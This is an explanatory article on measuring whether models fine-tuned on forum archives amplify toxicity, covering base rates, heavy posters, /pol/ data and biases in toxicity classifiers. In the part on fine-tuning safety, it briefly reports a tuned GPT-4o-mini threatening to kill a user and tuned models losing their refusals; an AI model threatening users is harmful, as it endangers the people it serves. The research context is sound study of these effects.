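# Whether fine-tuning on a subculture corpus amplifies its most extreme content

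## What it would mean for a model to exaggerate a community

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Anyone with an archive of an online community's posts and some rented computing power can adapt an existing model to that community by training it further on the posts. The adapted model picks up the members' jokes, jargon and habits of argument, along with their abuse. It is not obvious whether the model produces abuse more often than the members did, less often, or at about the same rate.

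Suppose that one post in ten on a forum is abusive, and someone trains a model on the whole archive and has it write a thousand new posts. If about a hundred of them are abusive, the model matches the forum's rate of abuse. But there are plausible reasons to expect three hundred, or thirty. Either error would be serious for a researcher who wants to use the model as a stand-in for the community, because it would misrepresent the members.

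### From archive to output

Language models process text as tokens, which are word-sized pieces. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to predict the next token, using hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages, code and archives. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text.

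The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the product of this stage a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so the opening of an angry thread tends to get an angry reply. Most people have only used safety-trained models, which developers have trained further on sample dialogues and human ratings to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen body of text, here the forum archive. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small correction. The model then runs on W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling number and the matrices B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8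 million.

The fine-tuning method can affect the result. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that adapters also shift a model's token probabilities less. Training a small adapter on a large archive could therefore produce a model that still writes partly like the original. Training for too long causes a different problem. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on several communities and stopped after two passes through the data, because models trained for longer tended to ignore the prompt and write only about the community's niche themes.

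The last step is decoding, which turns probabilities into text. Software can draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, always take the most likely token, or do something in between. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens.

### Measuring amplification

From here on, amplification means the share of the model's outputs that have some property divided by the share of posts in the training corpus that have it. The share in the corpus is the base rate. Suppose a classifier (a program that scores text for abuse) flags 1,000 of a forum's 10,000 posts. The base rate is 10%, though it would be different if we counted members instead of posts. If the classifier flags 260 of the tuned model's 2,000 posts, or 13%, the ratio is 1.3 and the model amplifies flagged content. If it flags 140, the ratio is 0.7 and the model attenuates flagged content.

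A model that reproduced the 10% rate perfectly would still, by chance, show a rate between about 8.7% and 11.3% in most samples of 2,000 outputs, so 13% is a real excess. With only 200 outputs, the range widens to roughly 6% to 14%, and 13% could be due to chance.

Much of the research on bias subtracts the two rates instead of dividing them. The choice matters mainly for rare properties. If open calls for violence make up 0.2% of a forum's posts and 0.8% of the model's, the difference is only 0.6 percentage points, but the ratio is four. The most extreme content on a forum is usually a small part of it, so a reader needs both the difference and the ratio.

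Comparing a model's outputs with a forum's posts means little unless the two are alike in other respects, and length is the easiest of these to overlook. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing something abusive, independently of the others, a post of five sentences has just under a 10% chance of containing abuse, while an output of twenty sentences has about a 33% chance. A model that had learned the forum's per-sentence rate exactly would therefore appear to more than triple the rate of abuse if its outputs were that much longer than the posts.

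The same classifier, with the same cut-off score, has to judge both the posts and the outputs so that they are measured the same way, although this does not remove the classifier's errors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed how much the cut-off matters in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained image generators on photographs of faces and of clothes, then used one classifier to label both generated images and real ones held back from training. For clear-cut attributes, the average gap between real and generated shares fell below 1 percentage point. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, it was at least 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothes. Many images with these attributes score close to the cut-off, so a slight overall shift moves a lot of them across it. Rudeness is also a matter of degree, so if a forum is full of borderline posts, the "toxic"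 share could differ sizeably between posts and outputs even when the tone has barely changed.

An evaluator also needs a baseline from the model before tuning, because untuned models can produce toxic text too. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), 4.2% of outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, exceeded a toxicity score of 0.5 even though the prompts were harmless. If such a model were tuned on a polite gardening forum with a base rate of 2% and its outputs came in at 3%, the ratio would be 1.5, which counts as amplification by the definition. Yet tuning would have lowered the model's rate, and the excess over the forum's rate may well be left over from before tuning rather than learned from the forum.

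### When the prompts do not match

Prompts are the hardest part to get right, because a forum's overall rate of abuse is an average over very different conversations. If 10% of all posts are abusive, for example, the rate could be 40% in quarrelsome threads, which hold a sixth of the posts, and 4% everywhere else. An evaluator who wants to see the model at its worst will prompt it with the openings of quarrels. A perfectly faithful model will then produce abuse 40% of the time, and comparing that with the forum-wide 10% would wrongly suggest that the model amplifies abuse fourfold.

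In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied something close to this in Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four plain prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these images with the share in training images whose captions named the occupation, drawn from the public collection LAION. They then calculated how much further the generated share was from an even split than the training share. On average, the model appeared to increase the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points. Engineers, for example, were 25% female in the training images and 10% female in the output.

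The captions explain most of this. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated gender for 68% of the training images of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts never mentioned gender. Among training images of engineers whose captions also left it out, about 10% showed women, the same share as in the output. Seshadri and colleagues then reduced the differences between captions and prompts step by step.

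| Training images and prompts under comparison | Average apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure somewhat understates the amplification, because a caption that says "female mechanic" largely determines the gender shown. For captions without gender words, the remaining amplification was 2.05 points, about a sixth of the original estimate. Both figures were statistically distinguishable from zero. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues also found small shifts, using generators that take no prompt, partly to rule out effects of prompt wording.

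Text models are at least as sensitive to wording. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) starts from the observation that small changes in the input can significantly change the answer. For a forum model, the natural remedy is to hold some real threads back from training, give the model their opening posts, and compare its replies with the ones members wrote.

### Why people expect amplification

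Most of the research behind this expectation is on classifiers. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) trained a system to label who is doing what in a photograph. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's labels. Across all activities, the system's labels favoured the already dominant gender by an average of 5 percentage points more than the training data did. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect in tightly controlled experiments, using artificial groups made by inverting some of the images. Partly biased data generally led to amplified bias, though the amount varied with model size, the amount of data and the stage of training, and in some conditions the bias shrank.

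Better training does not always prevent amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that, for one family of classifiers, even the best possible predictor can amplify bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose two thirds of the female health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A classifier gets the most correct answers by labeling every woman a nurse, which raises the share of nurses from two thirds in the photographs to 100% in its labels.

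The same thing happens in American voter files. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, examined a commercial file that gives each voter the most likely racial label. In North Carolina, its labels undercounted African-American voters by 28.2%. Of that, 11.9 points came from picking the most likely label, and the rest came from errors in the underlying probabilities. Drawing labels at random according to the probabilities removed the 11.9 points but mislabeled more individual voters.

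A text generator that samples its tokens works like the random draw, so it does not always produce the likeliest kind of post. If one in ten of the community's posts is abusive, the model's probabilities are right and the software samples from them faithfully, then about one in ten generated posts will be abusive. Decoding settings that favour likely tokens make the generator behave somewhat more like the classifier, so the difference between the two is one of degree.

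Another difficulty with applying the classifier results to forums is that picking the most likely label enlarges majorities. On a forum where 10% of posts are abusive, a program forced to name the most likely kind of post would answer "not abusive" nearly always, and abuse would almost disappear from its answers. The same mechanism would increase abuse only in threads where most posts are already abusive. Taken at face value, the classifier literature gives more reason to expect a forum's rare extremes to fade than to grow.

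The one text experiment in Taori and Hashimoto also shows that attenuation can happen in practice. They tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sentences from web pages, gave it the first halves of other sentences from the same collection and scored what it wrote. Their classifier rated 23% of the collection and 14.5% of the model's continuations as toxic, a ratio of about 0.63. The model was small and old, and no community wrote the collection, so the result is limited evidence about forums.

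The general view is still the opposite. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes language models as "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias", citing studies that compare their outputs with training data and with people. Comparing a model with people is useful, but it divides the model's rate by people's rate rather than by the corpus rate. Dividing by the corpus rate requires counting the corpus, which outsiders cannot do for most leading models. Partly for this reason, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained a family of base models entirely on public data. When they made most pronouns feminine in the last 7% or 21% of training, the models' gender bias fell on the targeted benchmark. Frequencies in the data do affect the output, but the experiment does not show whether they do so one for one.

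### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about models fine-tuned on a forum often claim all at once that such a model is as toxic as its forum, that it is more toxic than its forum, and that it has become unsafe in general.

Showing that a model is as toxic as its forum requires a ratio of the model's toxicity rate to the forum's that is close to one, measured on enough outputs to rule out chance, and preferably within each kind of thread as well as overall. This result would be unsurprising in a model such as GPT-4chan, which its maker fine-tuned in 2022 on 4chan's politics board, and it would suggest that training had worked. The model might still be unfit for public use.

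Showing that a model exaggerates a community requires evidence that extreme content is clearly more frequent in its outputs than in the forum's posts, with prompts, length and classifier matched. It also requires a baseline to show that the excess came from fine-tuning. Even a long list of appalling outputs is not enough, because the forum may contain just as many appalling posts per thousand.

Claiming that a model has become generally unsafe is different from claiming that it exaggerates a community, because the corpus may offer no rate to divide by. If a forum about cars never discussed poisons, its base rate for advice on poisoning people is zero or undefined. The only sensible comparison is then between the model before and after tuning, on requests unrelated to the forum. Tuning can cause this kind of damage without toxic data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*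 (2025), researchers tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and the tuned model produced a threat to kill the user for voting. They had seen nothing similar from the model before tuning, and the threat was not an exaggeration of what Dolly's contributors wrote. A forum-tuned model could likewise match its forum's rate of abuse exactly and still no longer reliably refuse dangerous requests.

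## How a forum archive over-represents its most active posters

An archive can misrepresent a community before anyone trains a model on it. The base rate counts posts, and on most forums a small group of members writes most of them. If those members are also ruder than the rest, the average post in the archive will be ruder than what the typical member writes.

In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 members, 50 regulars write 100 posts each, and 40% of their posts are toxic. The other 950 members write two posts each, and 5% of those are toxic. The archive holds 6,900 posts, 2,095 of them toxic, so the base rate is about 30%. The member-weighted rate, which averages the members' rates so that each person counts once, is 6.75%. The regulars make up 5% of the membership but write 72% of the posts and 95% of the toxic ones.

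A model that learned this archive perfectly would write toxic posts 30% of the time, an amplification ratio of exactly 1. It would still sound like the fifty regulars, so anyone who treated its posts as typical of the membership would overestimate the typical member's toxicity more than fourfold.

The size of the gap follows from a short formula. If n is the number of posts a member writes and t is the toxic share of those posts, then

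base rate − member-weighted rate = Cov(n, t) / mean(n),

where the covariance, Cov(n, t), is positive when busy members tend to be more toxic. Unequal participation does not open a gap by itself. If the regulars were toxic only 5% of the time, they would still write 72% of the posts, but both rates would be 5%. And if the regulars were politer than everyone else, the archive would flatter the community.

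### How few people write most of the posts

According to the 90-9-1 rule of thumb, 90% of a site's users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) says that nobody has tested the rule rigorously, but it also finds that a small share of users write much of the content. It covers 260 million comments that 6.2 million users posted from 2008 to 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. On average, the most active tenth of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%.

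Reddit is more lopsided. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, found that 20% of users wrote 84% of a month's comments, while about half of all users commented just once. Larger communities were more unequal. In small subreddits (Reddit's topical forums), 40% of users might account for 60% of the comments, but in large ones 20% or fewer often did. Because a big forum is more likely to include a few hyperactive people by chance, the researchers tested whether this explained the pattern. When they reassigned users to subreddits at random, most of the difference between small and large communities disappeared, which suggests that people behave differently in larger groups.

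### Whether the busiest members are the most toxic

Kim and Noh found that more active commenters on Naver posted hateful comments at a higher rate. Their classifier labelled 15.2% of sampled comments from the most active 1% of users as hateful, meaning that they attacked a social group, compared with 11.6% for the rest of the top tenth and 5.8% for the least active 40%. The difference was widest in politics but also appeared within other news sections, so a preference for political stories among heavy commenters would not fully explain it.

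The most active posters are not always the most toxic. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) scored about 123 million comments from a random sample of a million Reddit users, and a similar number of edits to Wikipedia's discussion pages. The most active users were the most toxic group on Reddit and the least toxic on Wikipedia. On both platforms the groups differed from their first comments, so heavy posting did not simply make users ruder. An archive of Wikipedia discussions would probably make the average contributor look politer than they are.

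Even for Reddit the evidence is mixed. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, found practically no correlation between how much an account posts and how toxic it is (r = 0.01). The two results can both be right, because a modest rise in group averages can leave almost no correlation when individual accounts vary widely. Even a weak correlation can open some gap between the two rates on a site as unequal as Reddit, because the covariance also grows with the spread in posting volume.

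Kumar and colleagues are also the source of the widely repeated finding that, over 18 months, 3.1% of Reddit accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment, and these accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments. Fewer than 3% of these accounts' own comments were toxic, which amounts to 0.8% of all comments on the site. Part of the concentration comes from the counting rule, which puts an account in the toxic group after a single toxic comment. If every comment had a one in 1,000 chance of being toxic, whoever wrote it, someone with ten comments would have a 1% chance of being in the group, and someone with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance. Heavy posters would be over-represented in the group even if they were no ruder than anyone else.

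Among the abusive accounts that the researchers could sort into types, occasional abusers wrote about 70% of the toxic comments, and serial abusers wrote only about 3%. The median occasional abuser posted 521 comments, 2.4% of them toxic, while the median serial abuser posted just 25 comments in all. Regulars who are toxic 40% of the time, as in the example above, would therefore be rare on Reddit as a whole, at least by this strict measure. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a similar pattern on Twitter, where a significant fraction of users post at least some highly toxic tweets.

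Readers tend to mistake many toxic posts for many toxic people. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what share of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was over 40%, but the actual figure was 3.1%. In the first of their surveys, people guessed that these accounts produced 38% of Reddit's content, close to the actual 33%, so they estimated the volume fairly well but attributed it to far too many people. They also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the actual figure was 8.5%.

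However, the 3.1% figure depends heavily on the cut-off score for calling a comment toxic. When Lee and colleagues lowered it from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of Reddit accounts with at least one toxic comment rose to 33.1%, and most of the gap between the public's estimate and the measured share disappeared. The higher cut-off is easier to defend, because when Kumar and colleagues hand-checked comments flagged at 0.5, only 19% of those from otherwise clean accounts were toxic.

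*Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) describes how norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and how people who see only the online norms misjudge what others think. A model trained on the posts learns from the same distorted sample.

### Readers, bots and missing posts

Members who never post leave nothing in the archive, so even the member-weighted rate excludes them. They can be a large majority on political subjects. AEI's *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors* cites Pew figures showing that, before the 2020 US election, about 70% of American social media users never or rarely posted about political and social issues.

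Silent members also differ from active ones. Lisa Oswald and colleagues set up six private subreddits in which 520 participants discussed 20 political topics over four weeks. *Online discussions* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) reports that people who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful tended to stay silent, but active users with the same impression tended to comment more. An unpleasant forum may therefore lose comments from members who dislike its tone.

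Automated accounts can raise or lower the share of extreme content in an archive. Machado and colleagues found individual Reddit accounts posting roughly ten million comments a month. Many bots are harmless, and some repeatedly post the same polite moderation notice. Adding 690 such notices to the example forum would lower its base rate from 30.4% to 27.6% without changing how any member behaves. Hostile bots can raise the rate. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ten of about 30,500 accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful content. Bots are also hard to filter out. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross community redditors* started from a public list of 320 Reddit bots, which it acknowledges was out of date.

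Moderators remove toxic posts more often than harmless ones, so deletions lower the share of toxic posts in an archive. If the example forum's moderators deleted half of the toxic posts before anyone copied the site, about 18% of the archived posts would be toxic. A program that copied every post within seconds would still record 30%. Copying the site after moderation gives a better picture of what the community tolerates but a worse one of what its members wrote.

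Some trainers keep only posts with many upvotes, hoping for better text, but the effect on toxicity is hard to predict. *Personal Narratives Empower Politically Disinclined Individuals to Engage in Political Discussions* (2025) reports that in political subreddits, politically active users' comments score higher on average than those of people who seldom discuss politics, so the filter would favour the regulars further. But Blumer and Kleinberg found that Reddit's most prolific users also had the largest share of comments with more downvotes than upvotes, which the filter would remove. The effect also depends on the community's taste. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that toxic comments drew slightly more engagement in subreddits that Reddit later banned than elsewhere on the site, so selecting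 for popularity in such a forum could well select for abuse.

### The /pol/ archive

The best-known archive of an extreme forum covers /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous site 4chan. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues published 134.5 million posts from about 3.4 million threads, dating from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan permanently deletes old threads, so the researchers' software checked the board every five minutes and saved each thread once it became inactive. About 6% of the threads had disappeared by then, apparently because volunteer moderators had removed them. Software failures left gaps totalling 22 days.

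The researchers scored every post that contained text with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. On its general toxicity scale, 37% of posts scored above 0.5, and on the stricter "severe toxicity" scale, 27% did. The board's base rate therefore depends on the scale as well as the cut-off. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.8% that Kumar and colleagues reported for Reddit, because they required much higher scores. The archive also omits the pictures that accompanied 27% of the posts, so it lacks some of the abuse and the context needed to understand certain replies.

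The dates an archive covers affect its content because posting surges around major events. The board averaged about 112,000 posts a day but received 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US presidential election. Activity also surged after Donald Trump's inauguration and on the day of the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. A model trained on the whole archive therefore gets more text from these days than from ordinary ones. Events can also change the tone. On Reddit, Kumar and colleagues found that the share of toxic comments jumped after the murder of George Floyd and during the attack on the US Capitol.

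The choice of board also matters, because a model of /pol/ is a poor guide to 4chan users in general. 4chan had 70 boards in January 2020, and /pol/ serves partly to keep content that is distasteful even by 4chan's standards off the others. For this reason, an earlier study of the board, *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), collected posts from the sports and international boards as a baseline.

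Nobody can calculate a member-weighted rate for /pol/, because posters need no account and the ID attached to a post links it only to the same person's other posts in the same thread. Users can sign their posts with a password-based code that works across threads, but fewer than 1% of the posts carry one. The archive therefore does not show whether the 37% comes from many posters or from a few thousand very active ones.

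### Posts as read, or members as people

Whether this over-representation is an error depends on what the model is for. Someone simulating the forum's threads, perhaps to test a moderation tool, needs posts in the proportions visitors see, which in the example means 30% are toxic. The regulars set much of the forum's tone, so a simulation that gave every member equal weight would misrepresent it.

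A researcher who wants to know what the members are like needs the rate per member, not per post. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Oswald and colleagues, warns that citizens and scholars draw false conclusions about the silent majority from what a vocal minority writes. Using a forum model instead of a survey risks the same mistake.

Popular threads reach far more people than obscure ones. On Reddit, 55% of accounts posted in a thread that contained a toxic comment, although such comments were under 1% of the total. To match what people read, a trainer would have to weight posts by views, which forum archives seldom record. Giving each member equal weight still captures only what members choose to write. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that people often follow norms they privately reject because they wrongly believe that everyone else supports those norms.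 A machine that learns from their words will copy those norms too.

For most claims about a "community", the member-weighted rate seems the better reference, because readers take the word to mean the people in it. But both rates are worth reporting. A model can have a ratio of 1 against the posts and 4.5 against the members, so either number alone would mislead readers.

### Reweighting by author

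A trainer who wants the member-weighted rate can divide each post's weight by the number of posts its author wrote. In the example, a regular's post then counts for 1/100 and an occasional member's for 1/2. Drawing a member at random and then one of that member's posts has the same effect on average.

Capping the number of posts per member is cruder than weighting. A cap of ten leaves 2,400 posts, of which about 12% are toxic. A cap of two lowers the rate to 6.75% but discards 4,900 of the 6,900 posts. Weighting keeps all the text, though much of it contributes very little. The weighted archive is equivalent to about 2,100 equally weighted posts, according to a standard formula from survey statistics (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

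After reweighting, each post from an occasional member counts fifty times as much as one from a regular, which increases the risk that the model will repeat it word for word. Occasional posters also include spammers and people who came once to start a fight. Where the least active users are the most toxic, as on Wikipedia, reweighting would increase the share of toxic content. Reweighting also assumes that each account is a different person, so someone with ten accounts counts ten times. Much of a forum's jargon and running humour probably comes from the regulars, so giving their posts less weight may also make the model sound less like the forum in harmless ways.

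Another possibility is to leave the archive unchanged and correct the model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied methods that tune a model towards an explicitly chosen distribution, such as one in which half of the generated texts mention women. The training signal in these methods is noisy, although the researchers found a way to reduce the noise. A trainer could in principle use such a method to set the toxic share to 6.75%. The model would still sound mostly like the regulars, because in the example they also wrote 62% of the harmless posts.

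## How toxicity classifiers misread forum language

Toxicity figures for a forum almost always come from a classifier, because an archive is too large for people to read. If the classifier's error rate differs between the forum's posts and a model's outputs, the result looks like a difference in toxicity between the two. Many of the classifier's mistakes involve features that distinguish the forum's language from other text, such as slang, insults between friends and code words.

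### From crowd labels to a score

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Raters marked 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or non-toxic, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these labels from the text. The network scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and its user chooses the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic.

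Jigsaw's Perspective API has been free since 2017 and became the standard toxicity classifier. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 50 that used it to measure online discussion. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

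Perspective's scores are easy to misinterpret. Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, and few forums are like that. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, a post with the same score has only about a 21% chance of being toxic on a forum where 10% of posts are toxic. An archive's average score is therefore not an estimate of the share of its posts that are toxic. Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it and ignores everything after the first 501 characters, so it misses abuse at the end of a long output.

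The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, which anyone can download and run. The 2023 study of models tuned on several online communities used it. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

Researchers also use language models to assess text. Some, called guard models, are trained specifically to flag harmful text. Others act as judges, rating text according to instructions in a prompt. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) scored the toxicity of fine-tuned models with Detoxify, a classifier, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate their bias from 1 to 5. A judge's definition of toxicity depends partly on the wording of its prompt, so other researchers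 cannot repeat a study that keeps its prompt private, even if they have the same model.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for a forum plugin that depends on the API, replies suggest using general language models instead.

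Perspective's closure will make it harder to build on older studies that used it, such as the one that found that 37% of /pol/ posts score above 0.5. From January, nobody will be able to score a new model's outputs with Perspective, so a valid comparison will require rescoring the posts with another classifier, which will probably give a different base rate. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on those texts.

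Even while the service was running, studies were hard to repeat reliably because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without always telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that researchers use to test language models. Between the original scoring, in 2020 or earlier, and February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the old scores were plainly mistakes. A sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01. Another 232 prompts moved the other way, including several with swear words inside longer words.

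If someone had scored a forum's posts in 2020 and a perfectly faithful model's outputs in 2023, a shift of this size would have made the model appear to cut toxicity almost in half. Retraining the classifier also changed how models ranked against each other. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity.

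### Harmless posts that score high

Words that name a group of people can raise a comment's toxicity score by themselves. In Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic. The classifier learned to associate the word with toxicity, and early versions gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

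Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. On test sentences about various groups, the chance that a toxic sentence outscored a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, with almost no loss on ordinary comments. However, they used a hand-made list of 51 common identity terms, and such a list would probably not include a forum's own nicknames for groups.

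Toxicity classifiers also misread dialect. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. Among tweets that the raters had not considered offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. A classifier trained on a different set of tweets wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. Perspective had the same weakness. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing, a score of 95%.

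Part of this bias comes from the raters. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked raters to score, from 0 to 1, whether anyone could find each tweet offensive. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect gave tweets in African American English an average score of 0.44, compared with 0.55 from raters who were not told. The bias persists in tools still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a model from the makers of Detoxify, and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

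Forum members also use insults and slurs among themselves without hostility. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets that contained slurs and were written by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned the tweets into 109 templates, inserted different slurs for LGBTQ+ people, and asked six gender-queer annotators to judge the results. The annotators considered 15.5% of the examples harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not.

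Neither the classifiers nor the language models could make this distinction well. Among posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, annotators considered at most 8% of those flagged by any system harmful. The systems were Detoxify, Perspective and three language models acting as judges. Telling the judges who had written the post and showing them four worked examples raised the best figure to 19%. The judges were models from 2023, and the test was hard because Dorn and colleagues built it from tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. But such tweets matter most in a count of toxic content, because they are the most likely to cross the threshold.

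*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, shows that classifiers can give harmless drag expressions such as "throw shade" toxicity scores as high as those for reclaimed slurs. One classifier gave its highest scores to gay men's slang and another to bisexual women's, so a researcher comparing two communities could get a different ranking just by switching classifiers.

### Hostile posts that score low

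Classifiers also miss hostility expressed without hostile words. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. One, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", is openly racist but contains no slur or swear word. In another, the writer complains that mosquito bites "fucking hurt". A classifier that relies on vocabulary would rate the mosquito post as more toxic than the racist one.

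The raters also disagreed with one another. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), while those with more traditional values tended to find the swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). In a second study of 571 posts, each rated by six people, beliefs had a similar but weaker effect on ratings of anti-Black posts. The views of the people who label training data can therefore affect what a classifier catches. When Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with the human ratings, the correlation was 0.29 for raters with more racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

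Commercial tools make similar mistakes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services. All five missed implicit hate, which uses coded messages instead of open insults, especially when it targeted LGBTQ+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, in which people quote or describe hate to oppose it.

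For forums with a political ideology, a classifier's misses may matter more than its false alarms. A model tuned on such a forum might use fewer slurs than the members but argue more often, in calm prose, for expelling a minority. Its toxicity rate would fall while its content became more extreme. A study of extreme views therefore has to count them directly, with its own definition and examples.

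### Whether newer systems do better

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested whether five open systems flagged harmless text or missed hateful text. The harmless cases resembled hate on the surface and included counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and friendly swearing. The hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
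|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Multilingual toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small (0.6 billion parameters) | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger (8 billion parameters) | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The three guard models (bottom of the table) are clearly better at finding implicit hate. PolyGuard misses almost none of it but also flags most of the harmless cases. The larger Qwen3Guard is better balanced but still flags a quarter of the harmless cases. Qwen3Guard's results also depend on whether its middle category, "Controversial", counts as flagged. If it does, the small version flags between 78% and 85% of harmless cases in ten of the study's eleven languages. The people who originally labelled the English cases separated implicit hate from harmless cases almost perfectly.

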